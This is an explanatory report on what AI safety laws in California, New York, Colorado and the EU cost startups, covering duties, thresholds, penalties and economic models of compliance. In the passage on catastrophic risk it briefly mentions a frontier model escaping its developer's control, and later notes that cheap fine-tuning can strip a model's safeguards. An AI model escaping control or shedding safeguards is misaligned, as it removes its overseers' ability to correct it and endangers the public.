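# What AI safety laws cost startups in lawyers, auditors and consultants

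## What AI safety laws require and which companies they cover

AI safety laws require companies to manage the risks of the artificial intelligence they build, sell or use. Depending on the law, a company may have to assess a system's risks, write and follow a safety plan, publish information about a model, report accidents to a government office, or explain an automated decision to the person it disadvantaged. Much of this work requires specialists. Large technology firms employ lawyers and compliance staff who can do it, but startups, meaning young companies funded by investors, often have nobody who can, so they hire a law firm, a consultant or an outside auditor.

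The dispute over what AI safety laws cost startups took shape around SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The laws in force in December 2026, or due to take effect within weeks, come from California, New York, Colorado and the European Union. They cover such different companies that a single figure for the cost of AI regulation would mean very little.

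### What counts as a compliance cost

A compliance cost is what a company spends, in money and staff time, to meet a legal duty beyond what it would have done anyway. The same duty can therefore cost one company more than another. For example, California and New York require a transparency report when a developer releases a frontier model, which both states define as a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Both accept a system card or model card, the technical summary that leading labs routinely publish with their models. A careful estimate would exclude most of the report's cost for those labs but include all of it for a newcomer that had no plans to write a model card.

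Legal review is usually the first expense. Someone has to work out whether the statute applies and what duties it imposes, then repeat the work when a regulator issues new rules. Documentation means writing safety plans, notices and instructions, and keeping records as proof, which Colorado requires for at least three years. Testing ranges from checking a hiring tool for errors to finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. An audit is a check by an independent outside body, which the company normally pays for. Staff time is easy to overlook because there is no invoice for it, but lawyers and auditors need engineers to explain what the system does. A company can also lose sales or a head start while a release waits for paperwork, and that loss is probably the hardest to estimate.

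Compliance costs here include compulsory fees, such as the one New York will charge the largest developers to cover a share of the cost of running its new oversight office. Fines don't count, because a company pays them for failing to comply, but the size of the possible fine affects how much advice a cautious company buys.

### How the cost reaches a startup

AI safety laws apply directly to some startups. Under Colorado's new statute, a three-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a "developer" and must write certain documents, regardless of its size.

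Other startups pay for compliance work because a contract requires it. Suppose a lender in Colorado buys a startup's credit-scoring tool and turns down an applicant. The lender must explain the tool's role within thirty days and, if the applicant asks, give the tool's name and version and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The lender needs these facts from the startup. Colorado requires the startup to supply some of them, but the lender's lawyers may well want more, such as a promise to answer questions quickly or a right to inspect test results. Investors can make similar demands before they invest, and so can customers when a law covers them but not the startup. These costs are hard to attribute to the law, because a big customer might have asked for much the same paperwork under its own purchasing rules.

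A startup may also pay a lawyer only to learn that it is exempt. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster advises companies that build foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) and do business in New York to start by finding out whether the law covers them. The answer isn't always obvious. A startup that fine-tunes a frontier model that somebody else trained and released, training it further on its own data, apparently doesn't become a frontier developer, even though the legal count of operations includes later modifications as well as the original training run. The definition in California's law depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, according to Gluck in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. A founder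 who wants to be sure will still ask a lawyer. The bill should be small, but many more companies may face it than the law covers.

### The laws as they stand in December 2026

| Law | What it is about | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a public safety framework and quarterly risk summaries | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
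| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Same thresholds, if the model has a link to New York; universities exempt for research | Close to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register and pay a fee | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Transparency and copyright; severe risks for the largest models | Providers of any size that offer such models in the EU | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; testing and incident reports for the largest models | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
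| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination | Providers and users of any size, for uses such as hiring and credit | Risk management, quality management system, technical file, human oversight, check before sale | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher; for small firms, whichever is lower | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
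| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Fair treatment and personal data in automated decisions | Developers and users of any size | Documentation for customers; notices, explanations and human review for individuals | $20,000 per violation, under the state's general consumer law | 1 January 2027 |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, while Colorado's law addresses the use of computers in decisions to turn down applicants. The EU's high-risk rules are closer to Colorado's law, although they also cover the physical safety of products, and its rules for the largest general-purpose models resemble SB 53. People on both sides of the debate often cite the cost of one kind of law when arguing about another. For example, an estimate of what a quality management system costs the maker of a hiring tool in the EU is a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, which doesn't cover hiring tools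 as such and requires different documents from far fewer companies.

### California and New York: two tiers of developer

Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

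SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, divides companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations by revenue. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety protocol, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal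 use.

A developer with revenue of $500 million or less has far fewer duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use, supported languages and a way to contact the company. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against staff who handle such risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities. It does not have to publish a framework or send quarterly summaries. According to Gluck, the state attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million only from a large frontier developer.

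The startups in that lighter tier are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but have few sales so far. A company that has paid for that much training has raised a great deal of money, and a transparency report costs little compared with its computing bill. Under the affiliate rule, a young lab inside a rich group counts as large however little it earns itself. SB 53 will normally require nothing of a startup that builds products on other companies' models. These boundaries could change, because the law directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions as the technology develops.

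New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, started out stricter and ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amended act defines large developers partly by revenue, using California's threshold, rather than by computing power alone. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one $3 million, and they delayed enforcement until January 2027.

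The remaining differences affect legal bills because a company that has prepared for one state cannot file the same papers in the other. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and that period can begin once a developer has reason to believe an incident has happened, even if it isn't certain. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years that names, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write further reporting rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For incident reports, the office may accept compliance with a comparable federal standard, which would spare developers some duplication.

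Neither state requires a third-party audit, but large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators. SB 1047 would have required audits.

### The European Union: no exemption for small firms

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies to any company that puts AI on the European market, wherever the company is based. It covers many more startups than SB 53 does.

The duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, began on 2 August 2025. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models released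 under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A startup that fine-tunes another company's model does not normally become a provider itself. The Commission's rule of thumb is that it does so only if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

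The high-risk rules are more likely to affect an ordinary software startup. They apply to AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and to AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must set up risk management and a quality management system, prepare a technical file, design the system so that people can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements. The provider may carry out this check itself for most of the listed uses, but regulated products more often need an outside body to do it. Small companies get simpler forms and lower maximum fines, but the law still applies to them.

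Most of the high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, arguing partly that it would save companies money. A startup selling a hiring tool in Europe so has about a year left to comply. It may already be paying for preparation, since a quality management system takes time to build and customers ask about it early.

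### Colorado: a new law in place of one that never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems and, in many cases, to run risk-management programmes and write yearly assessments of each system. Before it took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law repeals those requirements and starts on 1 January 2027, according to the official summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Cost estimates for "the Colorado AI Act" from before May 2026 are therefore based on the repealed requirements.

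The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. It sets separate duties for the developer and the "deployer", the business that uses the tool. The developer must give each deployer a description of intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for use and human review. It must also notify deployers of important updates. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. After an unfavourable decision, it must explain the tool's role, let the person correct wrong data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained human with the authority to change the outcome.

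Under the law's definitions, a company that deliberately changes a general AI tool into a decision tool counts as the developer, and the company that made the original tool generally does not. So a startup that turns a big lab's language model into a screener for rental applications must produce the required documentation. The law gives the startup some protection in negotiations with larger customers by voiding contract terms that would make one side cover the liability for the other's unlawful discrimination.

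Colorado's law has no exemption by size, and it applies to nonprofits too. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day under that state's privacy law. Those rules exempt a company that has less than roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Many startups meet all three conditions. Colorado's exemptions depend on sector. For example, the act mostly exempts a startup that provides services to a hospital under federal health-privacy law, unless its tool helps decide whom the hospital employs.

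Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. Business groups are still worried because the detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Crenshaw also complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses. The Chamber is a lobby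 with an obvious interest, but without that analysis, anyone estimating the law's cost has no official figure for the rules. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

### Whether federal law will override the states

As of December 2026, no act of Congress has pre-empted, or displaced, the state laws in the table, though the Trump administration has spent a year trying to weaken such laws, citing startups as one reason. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a process to discourage state AI laws, challenge them in court and possibly pre-empt them. A month later, the memorandum creating the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quoted the president's view that a patchwork of state rules "makes compliance more challenging, particularly for start-ups". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute,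 so to override one the administration needs Congress, a court, or an agency acting within powers that Congress has given it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, which was the federal government's first court case against a state AI law. Days later, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a federal magistrate judge had put enforcement on hold, and within three weeks Colorado had replaced the law. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the government's complaint relied entirely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not on compliance costs. In July, after the law's repeal, another federal proposal against state AI laws still cited it as an example.

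Congress could decide whether state AI laws stand. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would seem to affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act most, while much of Colorado's law is about use and might survive. EPIC, which has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, maintains that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard. New York's and Colorado's laws are due to start on 1 January 2027,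 so a startup that waits for Congress to cancel them is taking a risk.

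## Why fixed costs and unclear rules weigh more on small firms

Economists have two main reasons to expect a safety law to cost a startup proportionally more than a large company, even when both have the same duties. Some compliance work costs about the same however much a company sells, and a vaguely worded law makes every company pay to find out what it means. Both arguments are reasonable, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a particular AI law.

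### Fixed costs and revenue

Suppose a law costs a company a fixed amount F each year plus a variable amount that grows with sales at the rate v. If the company's revenue is R, compliance takes up this share of it:

F/R + v

The cost of reading the statute and writing an incident procedure is mostly fixed, while the cost of reviewing rejected loan applications is mostly variable, because more customers bring more rejections. As revenue grows, fixed cost as a share of revenue (F/R) shrinks towards zero, and the total share falls towards the variable share (v). Without fixed costs, a small company would be at no disadvantage.

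Wu and Liu, who run the driverless-vehicle startup PerceptIn, describe its compliance costs in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023). They also simulate how such costs affect a startup with $2 million in revenue and a "tech giant" with $20 million. Both simulated companies have a gross margin of 40% and spend 12% of revenue on ordinary expenses, which leaves 28% before compliance. Variable compliance costs take 5% of revenue from each. Both also face the same fixed compliance cost, which rises from $200,000 to $600,000 in the simulation.

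| | $2 million in revenue | $20 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance share when F is $200,000 | 15% | 6% |
| Operating margin | 13% | 22% |
| Compliance share when F is $600,000 | 35% | 8% |
| Operating margin | -7% | 20% |

The same $400,000 increase turns the startup's profit into a loss but reduces the larger company's margin by only two percentage points. At $20 million in revenue, the larger company is still small compared with the developers subject to the heavier duties in California's SB 53, which have more than $500 million. Under Wu and Liu's assumptions, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 5.12% of it on compliance, so companies gain most of the advantage of size by the time they reach $20 million. The startup in the simulation would break even again at about $2.6 million in revenue, so the fixed cost is most dangerous to companies that stay very small.

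The result assumes that F is the same for both companies. In practice, a larger company probably sells more products in more places and needs more departments to approve each document, which would raise its fixed cost. If that cost were ten times the startup's, the two would spend the same share of revenue. If it were four times the startup's, $2.4 million compared with $600,000, the larger company would spend 12% of revenue and the startup 30%. The startup therefore spends a larger share as long as F grows more slowly than sales. How much more slowly it grows is an empirical question that a simulation can't answer.

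Revenue is also an awkward measure for startups, because many have almost none. For a company funded by investors, it makes more sense to compare the cost with the cash it has left. A $300,000 bill uses a tenth of a $3 million funding round, which is nearly two months of funding if the company planned to make the round last eighteen months. For a startup that has raised $300 million to train a frontier model, the same bill is 0.1% of the money raised.

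### Rules, standards and who pays to find out

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court decides afterwards. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is a rule. A duty to take "reasonable care", the phrase at the centre of the argument over SB 1047's wording, is a standard. Most statutes mix the two. New York's deadline is exact, but a lawyer could spend some time working out what counts as the "reason to believe" that starts the 72 hours.

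With a rule, the government pays once to work out what companies should do, while a standard leaves each company to make its own estimate. Suppose researching what counts as adequate testing of a hiring tool costs $20,000. If 500 companies each do the research, they spend $10 million in total, and a regulator could probably have answered the question for far less. If only five companies need the answer, they spend $100,000, which may be less than the regulator would spend on writing a good rule. By this reasoning, vague wording wastes more money in a law as broad as Colorado's than in SB 53, which covers only a handful of frontier developers.

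A regulator may also know too little to write a sensible rule. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that watches what companies do before it decides how much to demand. The companies' early choices reveal something about their costs, so the final requirement may suit them better than a rule written without that information. Meanwhile, some companies do too much and waste money, and others do too little and have to redo the work. In the model, a large company also holds back on purpose, because the regulator may settle for less if it sees how little the company has done. A small company can't influence the requirement this way and has to guess what the regulator will conclude from watching everybody else.

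### How much care a company takes when the line is unclear

In the standard model, an unclear law can lead a company to take too much care or too little. The model comes from *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

An imaginary startup sells a tool for screening job applicants. Each week of testing costs it $10,000 and lowers the tool's expected harm (the chance of harm multiplied by its size). If a court decides that the startup tested too little, it pays for all of the expected harm; otherwise it pays for none of it. The table shows the startup's expected cost, in thousands of dollars, under three beliefs about how much testing a court would demand.

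| Weeks of testing | Expected harm | Testing plus harm | Firm's cost if the court demands 4 weeks | Firm's cost if the court may demand 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 weeks | Firm's cost if the court may demand 0 or 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 215 | 215 | 215 | 215 | 107.5 |
| 1 | 180 | 190 | 190 | 190 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 170 | 170 | 140 | 95 |
| 3 | 125 | 155 | 155 | 105 | 92.5 |
| 4 | 110 | 150 | 40 | 84 | 95 |
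| 5 | 102 | 152 | 50 | 70.4 | 101 |
| 6 | 96 | 156 | 60 | 60 | 108 |

Four weeks of testing is best for society because it minimizes the combined cost of testing and harm. A startup that knows the court will require four weeks tests for exactly four weeks and pays $40,000.

Now suppose the founder thinks the court is equally likely to demand two, three, four, five or six weeks. The average is still four weeks, so the law is no stricter on average. But if the startup tests for four weeks, it has a 40% chance of losing in court. Each extra week of testing cuts that risk by 20 percentage points, so the startup tests for six weeks to eliminate it. This costs $60,000, and $20,000 of that is over-compliance caused by the uncertainty.

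In the last column, the founder thinks there is a 50% chance that the law doesn't cover the tool and a 50% chance that a court would require twelve weeks of testing. A fifth or sixth week no longer makes the startup less likely to lose in court. It still reduces the damages, but the startup expects to pay only half of those, so it under-complies by stopping at three weeks. Testing for all twelve weeks would cost $120,000, more than the $92,500 it expects to pay if it stops at three.

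Calfee and Craswell express the balance in an equation. Let p be the chance of being liable at the socially best level of care, H the expected harm there, and s the amount by which one more dollar of care reduces p. The company over-complies when

s × H > 1 - p

and under-complies when s × H is smaller than 1 - p. The left side is what the extra dollar saves by making a loss in court less likely. The right side is the chance that the company would have escaped paying anyway. Over-compliance is therefore most likely when a little more care changes the legal outcome and the damages are large.

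The penalty matters as much as the wording. If a court charged the startup only for the additional harm its shortfall caused, the startup in the two-to-six-week case would test for three weeks instead of six, because a company that narrowly missed the standard would owe very little. Colorado's 60-day period for fixing violations should have a similar effect while it lasts, since a company that can fix a near miss before the attorney general sues has less reason to build in a wide margin. With a fixed fine, the startup would test for six weeks if the fine were above $60,000 and not at all if it were smaller.

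Large companies dislike vague laws too. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), by two law professors, Baker and Raskolnikov, describes a survey of 2,580 businesses in which three quarters would have paid higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning. Baker and Raskolnikov write in the full paper that even large corporations with good advisers will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. In their model, greater uncertainty about what the law requires costs a company money when regulators pursue worse violations more often, because the company loses more if it falls far short but gains nothing by exceeding the requirement by a wide margin. Uncertainty about whether a regulator will notice a violation does no such harm on average, and uncertainty can even help a company that needs a cautious regulator's approval in advance.

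The model assumes that companies care only about the average outcome. A shareholder with a hundred investments can think that way about a lawsuit against one of them, but a founder with everything in one company usually can't. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply when courts award full damages. This is one reason to expect vague laws to weigh more on small firms, though the cost of legal advice is probably a bigger one.

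### What legal advice is worth

In the two-to-six-week case, a lawyer who could tell the startup exactly what the court would demand would save it $20,000 on average, because it would do only as much testing as the court required, an average of four weeks instead of six. Real lawyers can't promise that, but one who could say only whether the court would demand the full six weeks would save the startup $8,000 on average. If the question was whether the law applied at all, as in the last column, a perfect answer would be worth $32,500, which may be why so much early legal work on a new statute concerns its scope.

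An auditor's report serves a different purpose, as evidence that the company behaved well. Suppose, again in the last column, that an auditor will sign only after four weeks of testing, and that the report would cut the chance of liability from 50% to 25%. The startup's expected cost would fall to $67,500, so it should be willing to pay up to $25,000 for the report. It would also test for four weeks, the best amount for society, instead of three. If courts gave the report no weight, the startup would have no reason to buy it unless a law or a customer required it.

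Now suppose the lawyer's exact answer takes 30 hours at $750 an hour, or $22,500. The startup would lose money by buying it, so it does the unnecessary testing. A larger company with ten similar tools faces the same unclear law, but it can use the answer ten times. That makes the answer worth $200,000 to the larger company, so it buys it.

Fixed costs also explain why small companies buy legal advice by the hour while large ones employ lawyers. Suppose an in-house lawyer costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, and outside advice costs $750 an hour. Hiring a lawyer is cheaper once a company needs more than 400 hours of advice a year. A startup that needs 80 hours would spend $60,000 on a law firm, a fifth of the cost of hiring. A large company with 1,600 hours of work across its products would pay its own lawyer about $188 an hour. Its engineers can also ask her extra questions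 at almost no added cost, while a founder who pays by the hour may decide not to ask.

Outside lawyers help narrow this gap. A law firm that has already studied Colorado's statute for forty clients needn't charge the next one for all of that reading, and many firms publish free summaries to attract business. Wu and Liu propose going further with "compliance as a service", in which a specialist company handles regulation for many startups and spreads the fixed cost among them. A good template from a regulator would have much the same effect. None of these covers work that depends on how a particular product behaves, but they make it doubtful that a startup must pay the same F as a large company.

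### When a vague law may be easier on a small firm

*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) argues that vague rules can lead companies for which care is expensive to take less of it. When a requirement is clear, companies with very different costs all do exactly what it requires. When it is vague, each company weighs the cost of another week of testing against a gradual fall in risk, and those with higher costs stop sooner. Companies also judge what is reasonable partly by their own situation, so a founder who finds testing very expensive will tend to assume that others do too and that a court would expect less of it.

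The hiring-tool example supports the first part of this, but it also shows that a vague standard can leave a small company worse off even when it leads the company to do less testing. Suppose testing costs a very small startup $35,000 a week because it has to hire specialists. If it knew that the court would require four weeks, it would do four and pay $140,000. If the court might require anything from two to six weeks, it would do three, but its expected cost would rise to $180,000 because it would run a 60% risk of paying damages. The startup also can't count on a judge to make allowances, since the ordinary legal test of reasonable care, as Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci note, takes only limited account of a person's own abilities and costs.

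A company with few assets may not worry much about fines or lawsuits, because it can't pay more than it has. To a startup with $40,000 in the bank, a $1 million fine is no worse than a $40,000 one, which in the example is too small to make any testing worthwhile. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) points out that fines and lawsuits may deter small firms less for this reason, and that such firms often have less of a reputation to lose. The startup in the two-to-six-week case would also do no testing if a regulator pursued only one violation in ten. Colorado has budgeted for very little enforcement in the first year.

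A startup with little to lose may keep its compliance bill low by ignoring the law. One that has raised $20 million has much more to lose, and its investors will probably ask about its legal risks before they put in more. When a small company saves money by ignoring a safety law, the public doesn't get the protection the law was meant to provide.

### Exemptions and the jump at the threshold

A legislature can remove the fixed cost for small firms by exempting them, as SB 53 does for most of its duties. A company then takes on the whole cost at once when it crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer earns a 20% margin and would owe $2 million a year in compliance costs once its revenue passed $500 million. It would need about $510 million in revenue, or 2% more, to earn the same profit as it did just below the threshold. With a threshold of $5 million and a cost of $200,000, it would need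 $6 million, or 20% more, because the cost is larger relative to its revenue.

Much of the evidence on how companies respond comes from France, where firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council and a health and safety committee. In the model in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), each firm either stays at 49 employees or grows and pays for the duties, whichever is more profitable. Firms that would have been only slightly larger stay at 49, while more productive ones grow past the threshold. French data from 1995 to 2007 show the same pattern, with a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. In the model, the regulated firms also hire less, which holds down wages and raises the profits of small exempt firms by about 7%.

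Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the variable part mattered more than the fixed part. This counts against the assumption that regulation is mainly a fixed cost. But many labour duties grow with the number of workers, while the work of writing a safety framework for an AI model doesn't. An AI law can still have large variable costs, especially if it requires a person to review individual decisions.

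In Kaplow's model, higher compliance costs, whether fixed or variable, don't necessarily justify exempting more firms. Exempt firms cause more harm per unit they produce, and a generous exemption shifts business towards them. But a firm that shrinks to escape regulation produces less, which may reduce the total harm. The marginal firm is indifferent between shrinking and staying regulated, because the compliance costs it would save equal the profit it would give up. For that firm, the legislature therefore needs to weigh only the change in harm.

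Companies can also avoid a threshold without staying small. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways a company might stay within the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. It might claim a research exemption for a commercial project, or add a person to an automated process so that the system seems to fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Yew and colleagues had found little evidence of this in practice when they wrote, and relied mostly on examples from other fields.

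### What data could confirm or refute

If fixed costs dominate, compliance spending should rise with revenue, but by a smaller percentage. Researchers can estimate the fixed cost, F, and the variable cost as a share of revenue, v, by comparing spending at companies of different sizes under the same law. In Wu and Liu's starting case, the small company spends $300,000 and the large one $1.2 million. The large company's extra $18 million in revenue adds $900,000 in cost, so v is 5% and F is $200,000. If real figures gave an F close to zero, they would refute the fixed-cost argument for that law. Researchers would also have to check that the small companies were complying, because a company that ignores the law may spend little on compliance. They would need to separate first-year costs from later ones too, since a company learns a new statute only once.

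If uncertainty drives up legal costs, spending on legal advice should be highest when a law is new and fall after final rules, official guidance or the first court decisions. If small companies pay the most for vagueness, their bills should fall by a larger share. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that lower uncertainty tends to make companies comply more fully and leave them better off. Colorado may provide a test, since its detailed rules were still in draft a few months before the law's starting date. If companies buy as much advice after the final rules as before, unclear wording was probably not the main reason for the expense. Over-compliance should also be directly visible, for example in companies that follow a law they are exempt from.

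When a rule applies only above a certain firm size, theory predicts a cluster of companies just below the threshold and a gap just above it. The size of the largest firms helps to show whether the cost is fixed or variable. In the model of Garicano and colleagues, a variable cost leaves even very large firms smaller than they would have been, but a fixed cost does not. Simple before-and-after comparisons can miss these effects. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) studied the abolition of a payroll tax that began at a certain firm size. The usual method of comparing affected firms with others showed almost no effect. With a corrected method, they estimated that the tax had cut the number of firms above the threshold by 18% and lowered affected firms' employment by 10%.

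SB 53's revenue threshold will be hard to study in this way because so few companies train frontier models. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would also grow from $500 million to $510 million in about ten days, so it has little reason to hold its revenue down. The computing threshold may be more revealing, since a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. Several models trained with just under 10^26 operations would suggest that the law influenced that choice.

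## Which startups SB 1047 would have covered

SB 1047 did not exempt small companies. Whether it covered a startup depended on the size and cost of a single model, not on the company's revenue, headcount or bank balance. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said this kept startups out, while investors and a startup advocacy group replied that the bill would cover many of them. Their letters were written in early August 2024, about two weeks before Wiener amended the bill.

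### Covered models, derivatives and developers

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered two kinds of model. The first was a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The second was a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million worth of computing power. The developer would have estimated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing when training or fine-tuning began. Salaries and data would not have counted, and even a company that owned its chips or rented them at a discount would have had to use the market price.

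From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the two thresholds for computing operations every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have followed inflation.

A "covered model derivative" was a much broader category, which included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy modified without fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. Making a derivative did not by itself create any duties for a company, which matters to AI startups because a large share of what they sell is a model combined with other software. The bill's main duties, including a safety protocol, a yearly audit, a signed statement of compliance and reasonable care, fell on the "developer", meaning whoever initially trained a covered model or did enough fine-tuning to pass both tests. The derivative category mattered mainly to that original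 developer. For example, a lab that released its model for anyone to download had to take reasonable care that modified copies wouldn't help cause mass casualties or a comparable disaster.

Under SB 1047, a model copy fine-tuned with 3×10^25 operations or fewer counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Any such copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less was therefore neither a covered model nor, under that clause, a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, because cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and the safety protocol was supposed to deal with that kind of change.

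The bill set separate duties for operators of large computing clusters. It defined a cluster as a set of machines, joined by fast data-centre networking, that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second and could be used for training AI. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator needed written procedures for recording who the customer was, how it paid and which internet addresses it used, and for assessing whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

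### Four invented companies

SB 1047 would not have covered a startup that pays a large lab for access to its model and sells a tutoring service built on it. The startup trains no models, so it would not have counted as a developer or had any duties under the bill. The bill would also have voided any contract term that made customers take on the lab's liability under the bill in exchange for access. But a court order against the lab, which the bill did cover, could have cut off the startup's product.

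**A $2 million fine-tune of an open model.** The dollar test settles this case, since $2 million is well below $10 million. The startup would fail the operations test too. The research institute Epoch AI converts operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip could perform in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. For chips of the Nvidia H100 class, Epoch uses a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations a second and assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main stage of training. At 35%, a chip performs about 1.25×10^18 useful operations an hour. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, $2 million buys 1.25×10^24 operations, about 4% of the fine-tuning threshold. If the open model was not itself a covered model, fine-tuning it would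 not have met this part of the definition, however much it cost.

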